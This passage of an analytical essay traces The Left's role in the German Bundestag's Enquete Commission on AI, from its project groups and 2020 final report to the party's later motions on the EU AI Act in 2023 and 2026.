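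It also recommended consistent labels for texts written by AI. In 2020 it was thinking of software that filled stock phrases with weather data or sports results, and it expected research and commentary to remain human work for the time being. Language models have since made that assumption outdated, which strengthens the case for labels.

### Tatti on the economy and work

Tatti and Butollo spent the first phase in a divided group. Some members associated AI with productivity, sustainability and a better life, while others thought it could worsen existing problems with social justice, jobs and participation. Members also disagreed about whether AI systems are neutral in themselves, an "empty shell" for their users' values. The Bundestag's *PG 1 Projektgruppenbericht* acknowledges that both sides could cite studies.

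The majority wanted the state to spend more on AI, especially on start-ups, applied research and help for smaller firms. It considered the three billion euros that Germany planned to spend by 2025 modest compared with the sums announced in China. It also called for regulatory sandboxes, as the FDP's Mario Brandenburg, a deputy member of the group, had done in the founding debate.

A minority objected that the state should not fund AI for its own sake, but only AI that serves the common good. The group did not name these members. Tatti and Butollo may well have been among them, since the objection fits Tatti's speech of 2018. But Röspel had also spoken about the common good in that debate, and other members could have held the same view. Elsewhere, the summary lists the SPD and the Greens, but not The Left, as disagreeing that data protection was an obstacle for Germany and Europe.

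The group on work offered more of what the Left wanted. It found that only six per cent of German companies were using AI in 2020, while another 22 per cent were testing it or planning to. There was therefore little evidence of its effects on jobs. Earlier waves of automation had created more jobs than they destroyed, but the group was not reassured, because AI might replace the kind of mental work that had been hard to automate.

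Its main proposals concerned co-determination. Employees and their representatives should help to shape an AI system from the moment the employer defines its purpose, and still have a say once it is running and changing. The reason lies in the technology: if a system continues to learn, approval on the day of its introduction does not cover what it does a year later. The group also wanted employees to have:

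- a right to propose and jointly decide on further training
- influence over the amount of work that results from working with machines
- easy access to outside experts, paid for by the employer or the public

People rather than software were to make decisions about staff. Personnel departments were not to feed their systems data that a person cannot deliberately control, and they would have to tell those affected what kinds of data they used, for what purpose and by what logic. Employers would pay for training that met their own needs, and public programmes would support people regardless of their current job.

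The Left had called for effective retraining in 2018, but the evidence that these proposals came from the SPD is at least as strong. Co-determination was already in the coalition's draft of May 2018. Röspel chaired the group, and its members included Lothar Schröder, an expert named by the SPD who had sat on the national executive of the trade union ver.di until September 2019, as Schröder and Röspel note. When the summary appeared, Röspel called work the SPD's central theme in the commission and said that protecting employees' interests there had been his party's job.

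### Too little time and a charge of leaks

The group on work complained that it had not had enough time for such a central subject. It had only touched on the future of the social security systems, and suggested that another body take this up after the commission had finished. For the Left, this was a serious gap. Tatti and Hansjörg Durz of the CDU/CSU had both raised social security in the founding debate, and the group on work was the best placed to deal with it.

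Time was also short in the full commission. The meeting of 10 February 2020 was scheduled to last two and a half hours, and the five talks took up about two. That left roughly half an hour for questions, a report from the chair, updates from three project groups and any other business. Only the talks were public. The Greens and the Left had voted against this kind of arrangement in June 2018.

The sharpest public complaint came from a governing party, the SPD. On 19 December 2019, when the first summaries appeared, Röspel said that the subject was too important for "political games and indiscretions" and that things had to change in the coming year. He did not say in the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Der Mehrwert von KI muss sozial sein* (2019) who had leaked what, or to whom, so the charge could have been aimed at the Left, another opposition party or the SPD's own coalition partner.

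Röspel also said that the commission's task was to show that AI can offer more opportunities than risks, and regretted that not all members had always understood it that way. But the mandate asked members to examine both, so those who dwelt on the dangers of AI, as some in the economy group had done, were keeping to it. On the day of the first meeting, Röspel himself had promised a balanced debate that would name the risks as well as the potential.

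## The final report, the Left's abstention and what came of the work

On 28 October 2020, members of the commission handed their final report to Bundestag president Wolfgang Schäuble. A photo caption from the Bundestag (2020) lists Petra Sitte among them, although her group had not voted for the report. The report, printed paper 19/23700, runs to about 800 pages. According to Schröder and Röspel, members held 94 meetings, including project group meetings, and added 71 dissenting opinions and six replies to the common text.

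### What the members agreed on

Members focused on "weak" AI that was already in use or likely to be within a few years. They thought it very unlikely that AI would come close to human abilities in the short or medium term, which gave them little reason to discuss the question Sitte had asked in 2018 about who dominates whom.

*Nicht besonders clever* (Hoffmann, 2020), an article for Jungle World, takes the report's main message from a summary. The message was that AI was "not bad per se", but that society had to shape it democratically, starting from an agreement about what a good and just life is for people now and in the future.

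Members wanted special requirements only for high-risk uses of AI and warned against putting all AI under suspicion. They wanted Germany to work for a single EU approach to risk, for instance with certificates, approval procedures and voluntary commitments. The SPD also wanted an "Algorithmen-TÜV", named after Germany's vehicle inspection bodies, to check whether software discriminates when it assesses borrowers or job applicants. Hoffmann reports that the members could not agree on one.

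The recommendations closest to the Left's aims were mostly about work. Lothar Schröder compared the report with 21 demands on AI by the trade union ver.di and found that the commission had met 15 in full, four in part and two not at all. The 15 included a ban on autonomous weapons, the early involvement of employees and a duty to disclose chatbots. The commission only partly supported a legal right to lifelong training and a stronger social insurance system into which online platforms would also pay. It did not take up whistleblower protection. Schröder was assessing a report he had helped write, and he used the union's list, not the Left's. But the two lists have much in common, so his result makes the Left's abstention harder to explain.

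### Why the Left abstained

According to Hoffmann, all the parliamentary groups approved the report except the Left, which abstained. The Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht* (2020) supports part of this account. It records the debate on 5 November, in which Peter Felser said the AfD had approved the report and Mario Brandenburg said the FDP stood behind it. Felser used the past tense, so the groups had already voted by then, presumably in the commission.

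Hoffmann quotes the press release in which Sitte gave her reasons. Sitte said the report lacked proposals for how a different European concept of social and democratic values could underpin the development of AI, and that it defined Europe's path solely by competition with the United States and China. She called this *Standortlogik*, the habit of treating a country mainly as a business location that has to beat other locations.

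In the debate, Sitte set out what had mattered to the Left but did not mention the abstention. Her speech combined subjects that she and Jessica Tatti had divided between them in 2018. She began with the balance between the common good and economic interests. She said the Left had repeatedly had to press for the common good, and that the majority had still followed the logic of competition because AI is a market worth billions. She expected AI to deepen existing social conflicts as a result.

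She then argued that Germany might produce a few successful applications, but that single products could not compete with the concentrated power in the data economy. She described the Chinese model as total political surveillance and the American one as total economic exploitation of people's data. The Left wanted Europe to cooperate and to regulate the platform market, which she considered opaque and dominated by a few firms. She also said AI had to contribute to social and ecological change, and here too she thought the commission had done less than it could.

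Her last demand was for binding ethical standards, with stricter rules for higher risks. In the same debate, Nadine Schön of the CDU/CSU opposed fine-grained risk classes and wanted regulators to look at how a system is actually used. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the model of the Left's expert, Katharina Zweig, also starts from how a system is used.

Autonomous weapons were Sitte's main example. The commission had recommended their *Ächtung*, a term from international negotiations that means outlawing or condemning. Sitte found it far too vague. She wanted the German government to demand an immediate ban as the starting point for talks. Schröder had counted the union's demand for a ban as met, which was a generous reading, since a government can work towards outlawing a weapon for years without a ban taking effect.

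Sitte was angriest about public participation. She said the majority had delayed it for at least a year and a half and allowed it only once there were results, and that this must never happen again in an Enquete Commission. Members of the Greens applauded, as did Brandenburg, who had just said that more participation would have been good. Anna Christmann of the Greens also thought online participation had come far too late. The experts' public talks had let people listen but not have a say. *Mit Künstlicher Intelligenz jetzt Zukunft gemeinsam gestalten!* (Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz, 2020), the programme for a public presentation on 28 September 2020, invited viewers to send in questions online, a month before the handover.

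### How the groups that approved the report defended it

For the SPD, René Röspel argued that the benefits of AI had to be social and that his group had secured recommendations to that end. The SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* (2020) lists four: more research on AI and the labour market, more research on how people work with machines, a public debate on the future of social security, and stronger co-determination, which is the only one that would change anyone's rights.

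In the Bundestag, Röspel asked his colleagues to imagine a company that replaces ten forklift drivers with robots while 20 new jobs appear elsewhere. The SPD cared about what happened to the ten drivers, even if there were more jobs overall. Members of the Left applauded when he called for more co-determination.

The CDU/CSU did not share Sitte's objection to competition. Schön wanted AI "made in Europe" to become the continent's unique selling point. She also wanted to replace the principle of collecting as little data as possible with one of handling data carefully. Her colleague Andreas Steier wrote in September that balancing opportunities and safety was the right approach if Germany wanted to keep up.

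The Greens' approval is the most awkward for Sitte's case. Their motion of November 2018 had told the Bundestag that Europe should not join a blind race with the United States or China but find its own path, guided by social justice and fundamental rights. Sitte asked for much the same two years later, and the Greens found enough of it in the report to support it. Christmann praised the report's European spirit, which she thought went further than the government's national strategy. She also credited her group with the separate chapters on climate protection and the pandemic. The Greens wanted more on rules for social media and wrote a dissenting opinion about it, but they still voted for the whole report.

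Brandenburg defended the compromise. He saw no sense in seeking agreement for two years and then writing an essay on how his party would have done everything better. The FDP had therefore dissented only where it really disagreed, for example on regulating AI in advance. He compared such regulation to coming last in a race and demanding a speed limit for the others. Felser called the report the lowest common denominator of all the groups, but the AfD voted for it as a first step.

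The industry association Bitkom (2020) called the report a reference work of lasting value. The praise came from an insider, since Susanne Dehmel, a member of Bitkom's management, had been an expert member of the commission. Bitkom wanted to go further than the commission on data and give up the principle of data minimisation. It also rejected any separate regulation of AI and wanted to build on each sector's existing rules.

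### Competition and the common good in the text

The report only partly supports Sitte's criticism. Schröder and Röspel reprint passages from it verbatim in their digest. They chose these passages for trade unionists, so business arguments probably take up less space there than in the full report, but both lines of thought are easy to find even in the digest.

In the chapter on ethics, members asked which higher goals people can commit themselves to and how they want to live in a world with advanced AI. They expected people to design the technology to fit the answer. That is at least the beginning of the concept of values that Sitte found lacking. A few paragraphs later, they gave ethics another purpose, which was to help people accept AI by setting clear principles. Without acceptance, they argued, nobody could realise the prosperity expected from it. They wanted an ethics that enables and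 promotes economic and technical development. By that reasoning, which is the kind Sitte objected to, a principle that slowed growth without winning acceptance would have little point.

The passage on competition law is similarly mixed. Members described how companies with large stores of data gain an advantage that rivals can hardly overcome, much as Tatti had warned in 2018. One of their suggestions was that companies pool their data, which uncertainty about competition law often prevented. Pooling data might produce more competitors, but it would not give the public more control over the market, which the Left wanted.

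In the chapter on public administration, members reasoned from the constitution rather than from competitiveness. The constitution entitles people to have a court review what the state does to them. Where the law leaves an official discretion, the court has to know the reasons for the decision. A learning system whose workings nobody can follow does not reveal its reasons, so public offices cannot use it for such decisions. They can fully automate a decision only if the law expressly allows this and prescribes a fixed result.

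Sitte's "solely" was therefore too strong. Schön and Brandenburg also said that their groups had written dissenting opinions in favour of freer use of data and less regulation, which would hardly have been necessary if the common text had been solely about competition. Sitte's criticism fits the economy group best. In the Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz's *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“* (2019), the majority called for start-up ecosystems and "moonshot" projects, while the minority's objection about the common good appeared only in a footnote.

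### Whether anyone used the report

In 2018 Sitte had feared that the commission's results would go unused. Daniela Kolbe, its chair, seemed to share that worry when she urged the specialist committees to read the report and asked the Bundestag to implement it quickly. Brandenburg told the government to start work on the "over 230" proposals.

The best evidence of what followed concerns the government's own use of AI. The project group on the state had recommended that public offices systematically examine where to use AI, and that ministries monitor its use and share their experience. According to Steier's summary, the group also proposed that as many officials as possible learn how AI systems work and how they can discriminate.

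In June 2023, Sitte, Domscheit-Berg and colleagues (2023) used the report to hold the government to account in *Künstliche Intelligenz nachhaltig und sozial gerecht regulieren*, although the Left had been the only group not to vote for the report. The Left had asked the ministries about their AI systems two years running. It concluded from the answers that the ministries were using AI extensively without applying the Enquete Commission's or the Data Ethics Commission's recommendations for the public sector. This is an opposition party's reading, but it is based on the government's own information.

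Other similarities are weaker evidence of the Enquete Commission's influence. The EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, puts the strictest duties on high-risk systems, as the Enquete Commission had recommended. But its members had asked Germany to develop an existing EU white paper further, so they may well have taken the idea from the EU.

The commission may have had some influence through its members' later posts. The CDU/CSU made Ronja Kemmer, its lead member on the commission, its spokesperson for AI. Christmann became the economics ministry's commissioner for the digital economy and start-ups, and in that role she answered questions about the AI Act in the Bundestag's digital committee in November 2023. Sitte also attended that meeting with a motion, which everyone else then rejected.

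### The motion of 2023

The German constitution lets the Bundestag tell the government what position to take on EU laws. The Left wanted to use this right while the EU institutions were negotiating the final text of the AI Act. In the motion, Sitte and colleagues demanded that:

- a public authority check every high-risk system before it goes on sale
- the law treat foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many purposes, as high-risk
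- biometric identification in public spaces, emotion recognition and predictive policing be banned
- people affected by an automated decision be able to have a person review it, and learn what would have changed the result

The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales* (2023) records that all five other groups voted against the motion in committee on 8 November. The SPD and the Greens, both by then in government, liked parts of it, including the labels for AI-generated content. The SPD thought it was too early to name a supervisory authority because the law was not yet final. The FDP called the motion the epitome of hostility to technology, and the AfD feared too much regulation for small firms.

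Kemmer complained that the Left had only ever brought up the risks and negative sides of AI, according to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung* (2023). That was unfair to Sitte, who had wanted looser copyright rules for machine learning in 2018. Kemmer had a better argument that foundation models should not all be classed as high-risk, because their risk depends on what people do with them. The Greens agreed, and Zweig had in effect taken the same view with her risk-class model. The Left countered that hearings had shown that the providers of these models had the greatest technical means to comply. That is a reason to give providers duties, but not necessarily the same duties as the makers of software that ranks job applicants.

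Sitte told the committee that the government was representing the single market very well in Brussels, but fundamental rights, democracy and the environment less well. She had made the same criticism in 2020, and now directed it at a government that included the SPD and the Greens.

### The motion of 2026

The member list in the Bundestag's *Protokoll der 63. Sitzung* (2024) shows that Sitte and Anke Domscheit-Berg still represented the Left on the digital committee in May 2024. Sitte left parliament in 2025. In 2026, Sonja Lemke was the first signatory of the Left's next broad motion on AI, *Gesellschaftliche Risiken von KI-Anwendungen ernst nehmen* (Lemke, Bünger and colleagues, 2026). Doris Achelwilm, who had signed Sitte's written questions in October 2018, also signed the motion.

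By then the AI Act was in force, and the European Commission wanted to relax it. Lemke and colleagues opposed this and asked for a stricter law. They wanted providers to be liable for the pay and conditions of the people who label training data, often in poor countries. They also called for protection against sexualised deepfakes.

| Subject | 2018 and 2020 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Make text and data mining easier (2018) | Make it practical for creators to opt out | Train generative AI only with permission and payment |
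| Work | Retraining (2018), stronger social security (2020) | Training about AI for public employees | Ban AI that monitors or rates employees |
| Risk | Stricter rules for higher risks (2020) | Official checks before sale | Wider duties to check for discrimination |
| Environment | AI for ecological change (2020) | Support the European Parliament's climate demands | Limit new data centres |
| Weapons | Immediate ban on autonomous weapons (2020) | No demand | No demand |

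Eight years after Sitte had called for looser copyright rules, the Left reversed its position and wanted companies to obtain permission before training generative AI on protected works. Lemke and colleagues explained that the rules on text and data mining had been written with other uses in mind, such as searching for patterns in scientific articles. Unlike those uses, generative AI competes with the people whose work it is trained on.

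The demands on public administration changed least. Both motions called for a risk assessment of every AI system in the federal administration and for a public register. In the 2026 motion, Lemke and colleagues accused the government of consistently rating its own systems, including chatbots, as low-risk, or of not rating some at all. They also objected to using AI for discretionary decisions, because courts can only review a decision that someone can explain. The Enquete Commission had made the same argument in 2020, but this time the Left did not cite it.

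The weakest part of the motion is its economics. Lemke and colleagues called the investment in computing power a speculative bubble with no real demand or productivity gains behind it. But they also warned that AI was supporting or replacing more and more work and that many companies were cutting jobs as a result. If AI can do that much work, at least some of the demand is real.

The committee, chaired by Hansjörg Durz, who had spoken in the founding debate of 2018, rejected the motion on 10 June 2026. The CDU/CSU, the SPD and the AfD voted against it, and the Left and the Greens voted for it. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026) gives the reasons. The SPD, again governing with the CDU/CSU, said that a government bill already met the motion's main aims and that events in Europe had made the motion outdated. The Greens,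 back in opposition, thought the Left overemphasized risks but considered the dangers real. The Left had moved its older demand for public spaces without biometric recognition into a separate motion, on which the committee reported the same day in the Bundestag's printed paper 21/6405.
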